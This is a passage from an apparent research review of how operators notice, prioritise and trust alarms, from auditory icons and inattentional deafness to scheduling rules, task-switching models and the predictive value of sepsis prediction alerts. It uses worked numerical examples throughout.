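An icon identifies the type of problem but not how serious it is. The new alarms therefore include a "pointer", a short burst of five fast pulses for high priority or three slower ones for medium. Shin, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Improved pointer in auditory alarms enhances response accuracy*, tested pointers whose pitch also showed whether blood pressure was rising or falling. Twenty-six clinicians and 19 students identified the alarms while fitting pegs into a board. They were right 90 per cent of the time with these pointers and 80 per cent with the team's earlier design. The clinicians were no more accurate than the students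 and took about 0.7 seconds longer to answer.

Edworthy and colleagues compared icons with tonal alarms in a task closer to a developing emergency. Eighty-three volunteers, mostly students, watched a screen for repeated letters while breathing, oxygen and equipment alarms sounded and repeated over about four minutes. The first scenario contained 12 alarms. Volunteers who heard icons correctly identified an average of about 10.7 alarms per scenario, compared with 9.6 for those who heard tones, and responded about 0.7 seconds faster.

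The team made the tones by modifying the general alarm, and the first two began with the same three notes, so a listener couldn't tell them apart until the fourth. This disadvantage may explain some of the difference in speed. Judy Edworthy also led the project that updated the standard's sounds, which the paper declares as an interest.

Neither study played two alarms at the same moment. Shin's team left 15 seconds between alarms. In the first scenario in Edworthy's study, the closest alarms were 10 seconds apart, and each lasted under four seconds. The experiments show that people can recognise the new sounds during another task and keep track of them as problems accumulate, but not how well people can separate overlapping icons, which was the weakness Lacherez and colleagues found in the melodies. Edworthy and colleagues also say manufacturers have been slow to adopt the icons, so hospitals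 may keep using the old sounds for some time.

### Clear alarms that go unheard

An operator absorbed in a task can also fail to notice a clearly audible alarm, even when no other sound masks or resembles it. This is called inattentional deafness. Aviation specialists had usually assumed that pilots who did not respond to a cockpit alarm had heard it and chosen to ignore it.

In *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit*, Dehais and colleagues had 28 general aviation pilots make two landings in a simulator, each with an alarm. Every pilot noticed the alarm when nothing else was going wrong. When it sounded while they were dealing with windshear, a dangerous sudden change in the wind, 11 pilots (39.3 per cent) did not report it or react to it appropriately.

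Only three of those 11 had already heard the alarm in the easier landing, while the other eight encountered the windshear first. Dehais and colleagues conclude that training on realistic cases can help pilots notice alarms. The order effect also suggests that experiments may underestimate how often people miss an unexpected alarm when participants know one is coming.

A pilot who doesn't respond to an alarm may have heard it and decided that it could wait, but brain recordings provide some evidence that pilots can also fail to notice alarms. In *Inattentional deafness to auditory alarms*, Dehais and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 13 pilots as they flew a motion simulator and responded to occasional alarm tones. In the difficult scenario, the pilots missed 57.7 per cent of the tones. When they missed a tone, the brain's response was already weaker about a tenth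 of a second after it sounded, which is hard to explain as a deliberate decision to ignore it.

Researchers disagree about why people miss alarms. One explanation, set out in *Attentional Selection and Allocation to Alarm Signals in Complex Environments*, is that two demanding tasks draw on the same limited mental resources. Another is that vision can suppress hearing at an early stage. Dehais and colleagues measured 13 pilots' working memory and their tendency to favour sight over sound before the flight, and only the tendency to favour sight predicted how many alarms they missed. This supports the second explanation, but the sample is too small to settle the matter.

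The kind of work people are doing also affects how many alerts they miss. In an air traffic control simulation reported in *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness*, participants missed 2 per cent of tones when they had nothing else to do, 28.76 per cent while guiding a few aircraft and 46.21 per cent while guiding more. Adding aircraft that they only had to watch made no significant difference. Having many decisions to make may therefore be a bigger problem than a crowded screen, although this experiment varied only the number of aircraft.

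In operations, heavy workload and a mixture of alert sounds often occur together. In *Busy and confused?*, Causse and colleagues (2022) tested the combination with 60 people who listened for a target tone with or without a simulated flying task. Without the flying task, they missed 0.53 per cent of targets when there was one tone, 1.11 per cent when there were two and 24.44 per cent when there were three, so confusion alone caused many misses. Adding a demanding flying task to the three tones raised the miss rate to 68.64 per cent.

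These percentages don't measure how often pilots miss real alarms, because a test tone signals no danger and participants may reasonably put the flying first. The rise from under 1 per cent to over two-thirds within a single experiment is more informative, since the participants had the same instructions throughout. It suggests that a sound people detect almost perfectly in a quiet laboratory may be a poor warning during an emergency.

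### Finding the right line in a list

Alarms on a screen can still be hard to find, even though they can't mask one another as sounds do. Stanton, Harrison and colleagues, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, describe different difficulties with older panels of warning lights and newer scrolling lists. On a panel, each alarm has a fixed place, but once the operator has accepted it, it looks like every other lit alarm and the order of events is lost. A scrolling list preserves the order but doesn't show where in the plant the faults are, and earlier alarms can move off the screen.

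When unimportant alarms are removed from a list, alarms arrive more slowly and important ones make up a larger share of those that remain. Stanton and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these two effects. Forty-five people who were not plant operators watched messages taken from a real power station, such as one reporting a fault in turbine oil pressure. They clicked a button to classify each message as one of four targets or as a non-target. Messages arrived every one, four or eight seconds, and targets made up 2, 6 or 10 per cent of them. When participants had time to spare, they compared pairs of rotated shapes, a task that stood in for routine plant monitoring.

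The share of targets made no significant difference, but speed did. Participants detected targets less well at one message a second than at one every four or eight seconds, and the two slower rates did not differ significantly. At the fastest rate, participants did worse on the alarms and about the same on the shapes, although they had been told to prioritise the alarms. At Milford Haven the alarms arrived every 2.4 seconds, which is between the experiment's two fastest rates.

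The finding about speed is better supported than the finding about the share of targets. Each combination of speed and share had only five participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The experiment also does not show that plants can safely run at one alarm every four seconds, which is 150 in ten minutes and 15 times the usual threshold for an alarm flood. Participants only had to match a message to a button, whereas a plant operator must also find the cause and act.

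Stanton and colleagues also argue that cutting alarms can remove information operators need. They cite a plant study in which only 7 per cent of alarms led to any action, and suggest that the rest may still help operators follow what the process is doing. They also cite an experiment by Sanquist and Fujita (1989), in which operators using a display that removed 80 per cent of alarms took longer and made more control actions to bring the situation under control.

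That display also introduced colour coding, so the missing alarms may not have caused the delay. Stanton's own experiment can't settle the question either, because its non-target messages contained nothing useful to participants. The claim is plausible for alarms that help to trace a fault, such as the low-flow alarms after a pump stops, but much less so for the cruise ship's spa pool alarms. Operators may also use less of the list than the claim implies. Stanton and colleagues describe an older study by Duncan in which seven alarms came up at once. Skilled operators never seemed to use more than four, and often used only one.

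## How do people decide which alert to deal with first?

Scheduling theory, the mathematics of ordering jobs, provides a standard for judging how well operators prioritise the alerts they have noticed. For each alert, an ideal operator would estimate how much harm a minute of delay would do, divide that by the number of minutes the alert takes to handle, and start with the alert that has the highest result.

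### The cost of waiting

Suppose three alerts arrive within seconds of one another, in the order A, B, C.

| Alert | Minutes to handle | Cost per minute of delay | Cost divided by minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 2 |

The harm could be lost production or anything else, provided that it is measured in the same unit for all three alerts. It builds up for each alert until the operator has dealt with that alert. In the order C, B, A, the operator finishes C at minute 3, B at minute 9 and A at minute 11. C and B each add 6 units of harm per minute and A adds 1, so the total is 3 × 6 + 9 × 6 + 11 × 1 = 83. The total is 98 if the operator takes the quickest alert first (A, C, B), and 116 in order of arrival.

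Comparing two neighbouring alerts in the queue shows why the rule works. Putting B ahead of C makes C wait six more minutes at 6 a minute, a loss of 36. Putting C ahead of B makes B wait three more minutes, a loss of 18. The swap makes no difference to A, because B and C together take nine minutes in either order. An operator who kept swapping neighbours until no swap reduced the loss would end up with the order the rule gives.

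Severity alone is a weaker guide. B and C cause the same loss per minute, so a label based only on severity would rank them equally. An operator who happened to start with B would then incur a loss of 101 instead of 83.

The rule also assumes that costs build up steadily, so a hard deadline can change the best order. Suppose A will trigger an automatic shutdown, at a further cost of 50, unless the operator resolves it within five minutes. The order C, B, A misses that deadline and raises the total cost to 133. The order C, A, B resolves A exactly at minute 5 and costs 89, so A should go ahead of B despite its low ratio. If the deadline is four minutes, A has to go first, and the lowest total cost is 98.

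If the deadline is one minute, the operator can't prevent the shutdown, because A takes two minutes to handle. The best order is then C, B, A again. Once an alert's deadline is impossible to meet, handling it first may no longer be best, even if it still looks like the most urgent alert on the screen.

When alerts have deadlines, operators have to compare different orders for handling all of them instead of ranking each alert by a single number. Three alerts can be handled in 6 possible orders, and ten in more than 3.6 million. Operators also have to guess most of the information they need for this comparison. An alarm list may show a priority, but it seldom shows how long a problem will take to fix. Operators who doubt an alert must also reduce the harm they expect from ignoring it to account for the chance that it is false.

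### Choosing among moving blocks

In *A Model for Dynamic Allocation of Human Attention Among Multiple Tasks*, Sheridan and Tulga tested how close three people came to an ideal order in a game where blocks moved across a screen towards a deadline. The researchers had pilots in mind, but the blocks stood for tasks in general and made no sound. Taller blocks were worth more, and a block shrank while the player held a cursor level with it. A block that reached the deadline before the player had cleared it disappeared and earned nothing.

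In the basic version, each block needed 5 seconds of attention and stayed available for 50. New blocks appeared in three queues, about one every 6.7 seconds overall. Sheridan and Tulga then changed one setting at a time.

| Change to the basic version | Average share of available value earned |
|---|---|
| None | 93% |
| Blocks moved 2.5 times as fast | 89% |
| New blocks appeared a third more often | 80% |
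| Each block took twice as long to clear | 65% |

Shorter deadlines hurt performance much less than extra work did. Moving the blocks 2.5 times as fast cut the time available for each one from 50 seconds to 20, but the players lost only 4 percentage points. Nobody could have cleared every block when each took 10 seconds and a new one appeared every 6.7, so the fall to 65 per cent doesn't show that the players chose badly.

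A better way to judge the players' choices is to compare their scores with those of a program that Sheridan and Tulga wrote to play the same game. The program worked out the most valuable order for the blocks on the screen, started on the first one, and recalculated whenever another appeared. It scored slightly higher than the players when it looked well ahead, and slightly lower when it considered only the next step.

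The program did best by planning the whole sequence when all the blocks were visible from the start, but when new ones kept appearing, it did better if it gave a little less weight to the later steps of its plan. A full plan may begin with a minor block that is about to expire, because there is still time for an important one afterwards. But if a second important block then appears, the player can finish only one of the two.

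Sheridan and Tulga conclude that when people have too much to do and new tasks keep arriving, they should mostly take the most important task first, even if another is closer to its deadline. When they have time to see what is coming and expect few new tasks, they should plan further ahead. An alarm flood resembles the first situation and the recovery resembles the second, so an operator might need to change strategy within an hour.

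*Automation, Supervisory Control and Workload in Flight Management* (Sheridan, 1983) summarises a 1980 journal article in which Tulga and Sheridan took the work further. Participants rated their mental workload higher as the load increased, until they could no longer keep up. Their ratings then fell, as though they were becoming less concerned as their performance got worse. If operators react the same way, one who reports feeling less busy may have given up on part of the queue, and a supervisor who relies on such reports could send help too late.

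Sheridan also describes a follow-up experiment in which three people compared the workload of 27 versions of the game. Their ratings depended strongly on how often new blocks appeared, but not on how fast the blocks moved or how quickly they shrank. He attributes this to strategy, which changed radically with the arrival rate but much less with the other settings.

Moray, Dessouky and colleagues (1991), in *Strategic Behavior, Workload, and Performance in Task Scheduling*, examined whether knowing the correct rule helps people choose the order of several tasks that they must finish within a fixed time. In their experiments, time pressure had the strongest effects, and knowing the scheduling rules made little difference. One plausible reason is that applying a rule takes time and attention, which people under pressure lack.

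The screen in Sheridan and Tulga's game showed players the value of each block, the work remaining and the distance to the deadline. The players' near-ideal scores suggest that people can order tasks well when they can see this information. Operators usually lack such a display, and those facing a list of alarms have to supply much of the information from memory.

### The pull of the task in hand

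Alerts also tend to arrive when operators are already doing something else. *Strategic Task Management*, a US National Academies chapter on teams under high workload, notes that operators must decide what to do next, how often to switch tasks, and when to interrupt one task for a higher-priority one.

Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria (2015), in *Discrete task switching in overload*, proposed a model of these decisions. Their strategic task overload management model applies when a person has several tasks and can do only one at a time. At each step, the person either continues with the current task or switches to one that is waiting. Four attributes affect how attractive a waiting task is:

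- Priority is the task's importance according to instructions or job guidance.
- Interest is how engaging the person finds it.
- Difficulty makes a waiting task less attractive, because people tend to avoid effort when they are already busy.
- Salience is how strongly the signal for the task attracts attention. A ringing phone is more salient than a message on a screen, and both are more salient than a task that the person has to remember unprompted.

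The original version of the model adds priority, interest and salience and subtracts difficulty, giving all four equal weight. Suppose a loud, simple alarm scores 2 for priority, 3 for interest, 5 for salience and 1 for difficulty, for a total of 9. A quiet, complicated alarm scores 5, 3, 2 and 4 in the same order, for a total of 6. The model predicts that people are more likely to choose the loud alarm, although the quiet one has higher priority.

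People also prefer to stay with what they are doing. Wickens and colleagues drew on 31 experiments. In the 15 studies that estimated how often people switch tasks, participants stayed with their current task about 60 per cent of the time on average. When they chose between an easier and a harder task, they picked the easier one 63 per cent of the time.

The 60 per cent figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points, but it comes mostly from very simple laboratory tasks. In many of the experiments, participants had to perform two tasks equally often and switch between them at random. Random switching would mean staying on the same task half the time, so the measured preference for staying is only about ten percentage points.

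The timescale is also much shorter than in a control room. Most of the choices in the data took place within about a second, and the model uses roughly 0.7 seconds as the shortest time a person spends on a task. If nothing else affected the choice, someone with a 60 per cent chance of staying on a task every 0.7 seconds would leave it after less than two seconds on average. The experiments support the idea that people are generally reluctant to switch, but the percentage is of little use for predicting the behaviour of an operator who spends ten minutes on an alarm.

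Some of that reluctance is sensible under the cost-of-delay rule. In the earlier example, suppose the operator starts on B, which takes six minutes, and C arrives four minutes later. B now needs only two more minutes, so its ratio has risen from 1 to 3. C's ratio is 2, so the operator should finish B first. If C had arrived after one minute, B would still have needed five minutes and its ratio would have been 1.2. Switching to C would then have been better, provided the operator could later resume B without losing progress.

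In extreme cases, people stop checking anything except the task in hand. Wickens and colleagues cite the crew of a Lockheed L-1011 airliner who became so absorbed in a possible landing gear fault that they stopped monitoring their altitude and crashed into the Everglades. They also cite the operators at Three Mile Island, who missed a critical indicator while trying to diagnose the fault at the plant.

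The timing of a switch matters as well as how often people switch, so switching more often won't necessarily help. Gutzwiller, Wickens and Clegg, in *The Role of Individual Differences in Executive Attentional Networks*, had volunteers use a joystick to keep a drifting marker centred while other tasks competed for their attention. They counted a switch as well timed if the marker was near the centre and not moving away. Volunteers who did better on a separate test of ignoring distractions didn't switch significantly more often overall, but they made more well-timed switches. That finding comes from 27 people and only just reached statistical significance.

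### How much does stated priority count?

Plants rank alarms on the assumption that operators will deal with the highest priority first. Laboratory research on task switching gives only mixed support for this. Wickens and colleagues found only three studies of priority to include in their analysis. In one, people who were told to put driving first preferred steering to dialling a phone by about two to one. In the second, a flight simulation, priority affected how long pilots stayed with a task, but not necessarily how likely they were to switch to it. In the third, which had four competing tasks, priority had a small effect.

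In his doctoral dissertation, *Switch choice in applied multi-task management* (2014), Robert Gutzwiller reports that both difficulty and priority influenced task switching in his first experiment. According to Wickens and colleagues, participants across the dissertation's three experiments still chose a salient, easy task over one they found more interesting and rated as more important.

In a more realistic test, *Visual attention allocation between robotic arm and environmental process control*, Wickens, Vieanne and colleagues trained just over 50 people to guide a robotic arm and manage a cabin's air supply on a simulated spacecraft. Some guided the arm manually and others supervised an autopilot. The air system developed faults, and a decision aid helped participants repair them until the last trial, when, without warning, it stopped giving advice. When the aid failed, those using the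 autopilot spent 83 per cent of their time during a fault looking at the air system, up from 73 per cent.

Interest, salience and difficulty together accounted for 96 per cent of the differences in attention between the eight conditions. Priority added so little that the researchers left it out. But they had told participants that both tasks were equally important, so priority was unlikely to have much effect.

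The 96 per cent figure also warrants caution because the researchers adjusted the model after seeing the results. They had expected difficulty to make a task less attractive, but participants spent longer on the harder tasks, so the researchers changed the model to treat difficulty as attractive. With only two tasks, participants leaving one never had to choose between alternatives, which is when the preference for easier tasks should appear. People may therefore be slow to start on a difficult alarm and also slow to leave it, but a new experiment would have to confirm this.

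Zabala (2020), in *Validating the STOM Model Using MATB II and Eye-tracking*, tested priority more directly. He gave 27 people four tasks resembling cockpit work: tracking a moving target with a joystick, watching lights and gauges, following radio instructions and managing fuel. He told one group to prioritise tracking and the other to treat all four tasks equally. Afterwards, the first group rated tracking as a higher priority than the second did (an average of 5.5 compared with 2.3). But the groups didn't differ significantly in how often they switched to or from tracking, and the first group was no better at it.

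These participants had evidently understood the instruction, but it didn't measurably change which task they turned to. Difficulty did affect their choice, as they switched to the tracking task about 24 times per trial when it was hard and 20 when it was easy. With 27 people divided into two groups, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of priority. The groups also differed from the start, since the one Zabala later told to prioritise tracking had rated it lower during practice.

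Zabala describes a 2017 experiment by Gutzwiller and Sitzman with a similar result. Telling people which of four tasks to prioritise changed neither how often they switched nor how long they spent on a task. Researchers have since used the term "priority neglect" for the possibility that overloaded people stop using priority to guide their attention. Wickens and Gutzwiller (2017), in *The Status of the Strategic Task Overload Model (STOM)*, report growing support for the model but say the research has also exposed uncertainties that need more work.

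Priority seems to have more influence on how operators handle plant alarms. *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, a Chemical Processing trade article on research into operators' limits, reports that low-priority alarms back up at 30 alarms in ten minutes. This suggests that operators deal with higher-priority alarms first, since alarms of every priority should back up if operators ignored it. The research assumed that operators had no other work, so it leaves out the competing tasks that seem to weaken the effect of priority in the other experiments.

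The two bodies of evidence may not conflict, because they concern different kinds of priority. Participants in Zabala's experiment heard an instruction once, giving priority to a whole task, and had to remember it for ten minutes. An alarm's priority usually appears with the alarm, often as a colour, which may also make the alarm more noticeable. People who forget an instruction under load might therefore still respond to a red label.

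### Priority against reliability

The more important of two alarms may come from the less reliable system. In *The Effects of Relative System Reliability and Prioritization on Alarm Reaction Patterns*, Newlin, Bustamante and colleagues (2006) studied how priority and reliability affect which alarm people respond to first. Sixty-one undergraduates performed a tracking task and reset gauges when alarms called for it. They responded first to the higher-priority alarm when the two were equally reliable, and to the more reliable one when the priorities were equal.

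Newlin and colleagues also predicted that people would respond to a more important alarm before a more reliable one. Their summary of the results covers only cases in which either importance or reliability was constant, so it doesn't show whether this prediction held. An ideal operator would sometimes favour importance and sometimes reliability. For example, if an alarm is true half the time and each minute of delay in responding to a true one does 10 units of harm, the expected harm is 5 units a minute. The ideal operator would deal with it before an alarm that is certain to be true and does 4 units of harm a minute, but after one that is certain and does 6.

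*Alarm Relevance and Reliability* (Newlin, 2008) reports that pilots in a simulator trusted a more reliable alarm system more, but didn't respond to it differently. The 20 pilots flew a round trip between Washington Dulles and Boston Logan and received 20 cabin pressure alarms, which were true either 60 or 80 per cent of the time.

The pilots in the study responded to cabin pressure alarms faster and more often above 25,000 feet, where they considered the alarms more relevant. The same alarm indicates a greater danger where the air is thinner, and a fixed priority label would not reflect this. Because the study tested only cabin pressure alarms, it shows what makes pilots respond promptly but not how they would choose between two different alarms.

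### Alarms in a railway control room

Laboratory participants know little about the system beyond what the researchers tell them. Experienced operators can draw on much more knowledge. Dadashi, Wilson and colleagues found this in a London control room that supplies electricity to railway lines (*Alarm handling for health monitoring*, 2016). They observed six operators, half of the room's workforce, for 18 hours over two day shifts and two night shifts. The operators handled 22 conventional alarms and after each one explained what they had done.

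The control system gives each alarm a priority from one to six, with one being the highest. A banner on the screen can hold up to seven unacknowledged alarms. If there are more, an arrow appears in the colour of the highest-priority alarm that doesn't fit.

When several alarms arrived, the operators said they used their experience to decide which to handle first. They considered the type of alarm and the location of the failed equipment to estimate the effect on trains. Their main aims were to keep people safe and reduce delays. A priority that engineers have set in advance can't account for a busy commuter train approaching the dead section of track, but an operator who knows the timetable can.

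Operators also judged how serious an alarm was by comparing it with an earlier one that it closely resembled. If the match was incomplete, they filled in the missing details from experience and then tried the remedies that had worked before. Dadashi and colleagues call these strategies similarity matching, extrapolation, and trial and error.

Half of the 22 alarms were expected, because maintenance or testing on the track had caused them. Operators usually accepted these without consulting other sources of information. This saved time, but an unexpected fault can occur in the same area as the maintenance, and the operators recalled cases in which they had at first attributed the alarm from such a fault to the work on the track. They noticed the mistake in time, but Dadashi and colleagues say it would otherwise have led to major problems.

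Operators classified six of the unexpected alarms as having too much information, such as the same indication on several screens, and five as having too little. The alarms with too much information took about twice as long to handle as those with too little. This suggests that sorting through duplicates can take longer than searching for a missing fact, but the groups are too small for a firm conclusion.

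The study is better evidence of how experienced operators reason than of how they handle overload. Twenty-two alarms in 18 hours is about 1.2 an hour, well below the target of six an hour for a process plant. The operators were often busy with other work when an alarm arrived, but they seldom had to choose among many alarms at once. They also picked their strategies from a list the researchers showed them, which may have made their thinking sound more orderly than it was.

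### Are shortcuts mistakes?

One view is that shortcuts distort the order in which operators respond to alarms. Operators who deal with familiar alarms first may leave a rare and dangerous one waiting. Those who group alarms by location may assume that an unrelated fault belongs to the group. Dadashi and colleagues warn that operators can match an alarm to the wrong past case and clear it on that basis.

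But they also defend operators' use of heuristics, or mental shortcuts, which they write "are not shortcomings or workarounds". They argue that people use heuristics in all kinds of activity and that designers should support these shortcuts instead of ignoring them. For example, a system could show the operator earlier alarms from the same equipment, which would make a false match easier to spot.

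The cost-of-delay rule helps show when each view is right. Suppose a familiar alarm takes one minute to handle and causes 2 units of loss for each minute it goes unresolved, while an unfamiliar one takes eight minutes and causes 8 units a minute. The total loss is 74 units if the operator handles the familiar alarm first and 82 if they handle it second. The shortcut gives the better order here because it delays the unfamiliar alarm by only a minute, even though that alarm causes four times as much loss per minute.

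If the unfamiliar alarm costs 20 a minute, it should go first, but starting with the familiar one adds only 4 to the total cost (182 compared with 178). The loss grows with the number of familiar alarms. With twenty of them, clearing them all first costs 80 more than starting with the unfamiliar one. If the unfamiliar alarm also has a deadline of 15 minutes, an operator who clears eight familiar alarms first will miss that deadline. Dealing with familiar alarms first can therefore work well on an ordinary shift but fail badly in an alarm flood.

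Grouping by location also has benefits and risks. Faults often spread to neighbouring equipment, so one diagnosis may explain several alarms, and investigating them together saves time. Nearby alarms can also affect whether people believe an alarm. In *Behavioral Influences of Proximal Alarms*, Gilson, Mouloua and colleagues (2001) told participants that a test alarm was true only 50 or 60 per cent of the time. When other alarms were present, participants' confidence in it or their rate of responding ranged from 23 to 97 per cent. Nearby alarms are useful evidence only if they don't share a faulty sensor or power supply.

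The railway study did not measure how often grouping alarms by location saved time or how often it hid a real fault, so its overall value in that control room is unknown. Operators could check their assumptions by telephone, which they used much more for expected alarms than for unexpected ones, often to talk to the maintenance team on the track. A short call can establish whether the team's work caused an alarm, but an operator who is already sure it did has little reason to call.

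## How do false and uncertain alerts change the order of response?

Operators have a reason to postpone alerts they doubt, and the doubt is often justified, because even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when the condition it detects is rare. A priority label based on severity doesn't reflect how likely the alert is to be false, so operators have to adjust the ranking themselves, and experiments show that they do this imperfectly.

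### Why most alerts about rare conditions are false

Three numbers determine a system's positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are true. The base rate is the share of cases in which the condition is present. Sensitivity is the share of those cases that set off an alert. The false-alert rate is the share of cases without the condition that set off an alert.

Suppose a system checks 10,000 cases. The condition is present in 1 case in 100, sensitivity is 90 per cent and the false-alert rate is 5 per cent. Of the 100 cases with the condition, 90 set off an alert. Of the 9,900 without it, 495 do. That makes 585 alerts, of which 90 are true, or about 15 per cent. As a formula:

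Positive predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-alert rate)

If the system caught every case, the share of true alerts would rise only to 17 per cent, whereas halving the false-alert rate would raise it to 27 per cent. If the condition were present in 1 case in 10, 67 per cent of the original system's alerts would be true. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have a low predictive value.

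Hospital data give similar results. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied a learned model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 of 31,951 hospital stays (3.3 per cent). The model's sensitivity was 62 per cent and its false-alert rate was 12.4 per cent. With these figures, the formula gives a predictive value of 14.5 per cent, which matches the value they report.

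However, alerts can be less trustworthy for a group with a higher base rate. In the same data, patients over 69 had sepsis ten times as often as those under 34, but only 13.7 per cent of their alerts were true, compared with 22.9 per cent for the younger group. The model flagged about 32 per cent of the older patients who didn't have sepsis and under 1 per cent of the younger ones. A nurse who took alerts about older patients more seriously because sepsis is more common among them would be making a mistake.

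### A doubtful emergency and a likely minor fault

Suppose an alert's severity is the harm that each minute of delay causes if the alert is true. Alert A has a severity of 10 and is true 15 per cent of the time, while alert B has a severity of 3 and is true 80 per cent of the time. The expected harm from each minute of delay is 1.5 for A and 2.4 for B. If both take equally long to handle, B should come first, even though its severity is lower. A would have to be true more than 24 per cent of the time to come first.

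False alerts often take less time than true ones, though, and this can reverse the order. Suppose the operator needs one minute to check whether either alert is true, and ten more to fix the problem if it is. A will take 2.5 minutes on average and B will take 9. If the operator handles A first, B waits 2.5 minutes at 2.4 a minute, a loss of 6. If the operator handles B first, A waits 9 minutes at 1.5 a minute, a loss of 13.5. The operator should therefore start with A, the doubtful emergency, because it can probably be dismissed quickly.

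The best order therefore depends on how easily the operator can check an alert, which is a reason to rank unexplained risk scores lower.

### Responding as often as the alarm is true

Operators usually have to learn from experience how often an alarm is true, and they use what they learn. For example, students in an experiment by Newlin and colleagues responded first to the more reliable of two equally important alarms. But people who receive a series of alarms from one unreliable source tend to respond to only some of them.

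Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90 per cent of participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true. Under this pattern, which psychologists call probability matching, someone who believes that 60 per cent of alarms are true responds to about 60 per cent of them. The other 10 per cent responded to all of the alarms or none.

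Matching is a poor strategy if the operator can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 15 of 100 alarms are true, and missing a true one carries a penalty of 10. The table compares three strategies at two penalties for responding.

| Strategy | Total cost if each response costs 1 | Total cost if each response costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to all 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Respond to 15 at random | 142.5 | 157.5 |
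| Respond to none | 150 | 150 |

Matching, or answering alarms in proportion to how often they are true, is never the best strategy. The operator should answer every alarm when responding takes little effort, and none when it takes a lot. In *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, Ellerby and Tunney describe the same tendency to match in choices that don't involve alarms. People spread their choices across options with different chances of reward, even when this lowers their total reward.

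An operator who responds to 15 alarms in 100 may still be doing well if other information helps them choose which ones. If they picked exactly the 15 true alarms, the total in the first column would be only 15. We can't tell from the response rate alone whether an operator is guessing or choosing skilfully. If operators are guessing, the order in which they handle identical bursts of alarms will vary.

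### Acting on alerts and trusting silence

Trust in an alert system has two parts: compliance, which is acting when there is an alert, and reliance, which is relaxing when there isn't one. In the example of 10,000 cases, 9,415 produce no alert and only 10 of those have the condition, so the absence of an alert is correct 99.9 per cent of the time. An operator could therefore reasonably doubt most of this system's alerts and still relax when there are none.

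The distinction grew out of an experiment in Meyer's (2001) *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings*. Meyer varied how valid a warning was and how close it appeared to the information participants were judging. Participants improved with practice and partly adjusted to the warning's validity, but they kept responding to invalid warnings throughout. Invalid warnings were especially hard to ignore when the display combined them with the other information.

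In that study, participants gave worthless warnings too much weight rather than neglecting them. Trust also only partly explains how people respond to warnings. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), which sets out the distinction more fully, divides the influences on people's responses into normative, task and operator factors.

An operator who has seen many false alerts from the cooling system will comply with them less readily and put the next one further down the queue. If the system has instead failed without an alert, the operator may rely less on its silence and keep checking its gauges, which delays the response to alerts from other systems.

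### When distrust spreads to another system

Operators who monitor several systems need to estimate each one's reliability separately. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, tested whether people do this. Thirty-six participants simulated flying a drone by keeping a cursor on a moving target while they monitored two gauges. Each gauge had an automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants combined their experience of both aids into one overall impression instead of judging each aid independently.

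An operator who treats two systems as equally reliable can respond to their alerts in the wrong order. Suppose one system's alerts are true 95 per cent of the time and another's 55 per cent. The more reliable system reports a problem of severity 4 and the other reports one of severity 6. Multiplying each severity by the chance that the alert is true gives expected losses of 3.8 and 3.3, so the more reliable system's alert should come first. An operator who thinks both systems are right 75 per cent of the time will estimate 3 and 4.5, and will start with the less reliable system's alert.

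A single estimate for all the systems can be reasonable when the operator has seen only a few alerts from each, or when the systems share a sensor or software. Keller and Rice's experiment used simple gauge aids, so it doesn't show whether people combine their impressions of AI systems in the same way.

### Is it a mistake to ignore an alarm that is usually false?

The usual explanation for ignored alarms is the "cry wolf" effect, in which each false alarm reduces the operator's trust until they ignore a true one. One objection is that ignoring an alarm that is often false can be the right decision. In the second column of the table above, an operator who ignores all 100 alarms does better than one who answers them all, even though 15 real problems go unattended. After an accident, investigators see the true alarm that the operator ignored, but they may not see the many false ones that the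 operator was right to ignore.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. Someone weighing costs should respond more readily when the danger is greater, and shouldn't care whether an alarm is true 60 or 80 per cent of the time if both figures are high enough to justify a response. Pilots in the cabin pressure simulation described earlier followed this pattern, since altitude affected their responses but reliability didn't.

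Probability matching (responding to an alarm about as often as it is true) and judging separate systems by one combined impression don't fit so well with careful weighing. The evidence as a whole suggests that people are right to discount unreliable alarms but often do so in the wrong way. A decision that makes sense for the operator can also be wrong for the organisation. For example, a nurse who answers a doubtful alarm loses several minutes, but if the nurse ignores a true one, most of the harm falls on the patient.

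### How often are sepsis alerts true?

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent field evaluation of AI alerts in this area. It covers the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which Tuttle and colleagues also studied. Epic, which makes medical records software, reported in August 2025 that 731 hospitals were using the model. The model gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

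Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems where the model was in live use. For each system, they found the score threshold that would catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases before onset. At that threshold, 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients went on to develop sepsis. Their figures imply that the model would flag roughly 50 to 190 patients in every 1,000. With the original version, only 7 to 14 per cent of flagged patients developed sepsis.

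These percentages cover each patient's whole hospital stay. A nurse deciding whom to see first needs to know whether the patient is likely to develop sepsis soon, and the percentages for that are much lower.

| | Wong and colleagues | Tuttle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13–26% | 14.5% |
| Scores above the threshold that preceded sepsis within hours | 3–5% (12 hours) | 4% (8 hours) |
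| False alerts for each true one, by that second measure | About 20–34 | 24 |

The second measure counts each repeated high score for the same patient, so if the hospital silenced repeats, it would overstate how often staff had to stop and look. Tuttle and colleagues also tested a version that Epic hadn't adjusted to local patients, and clinicians couldn't see its scores. The two studies still agree closely, although they used different hospitals and thresholds.

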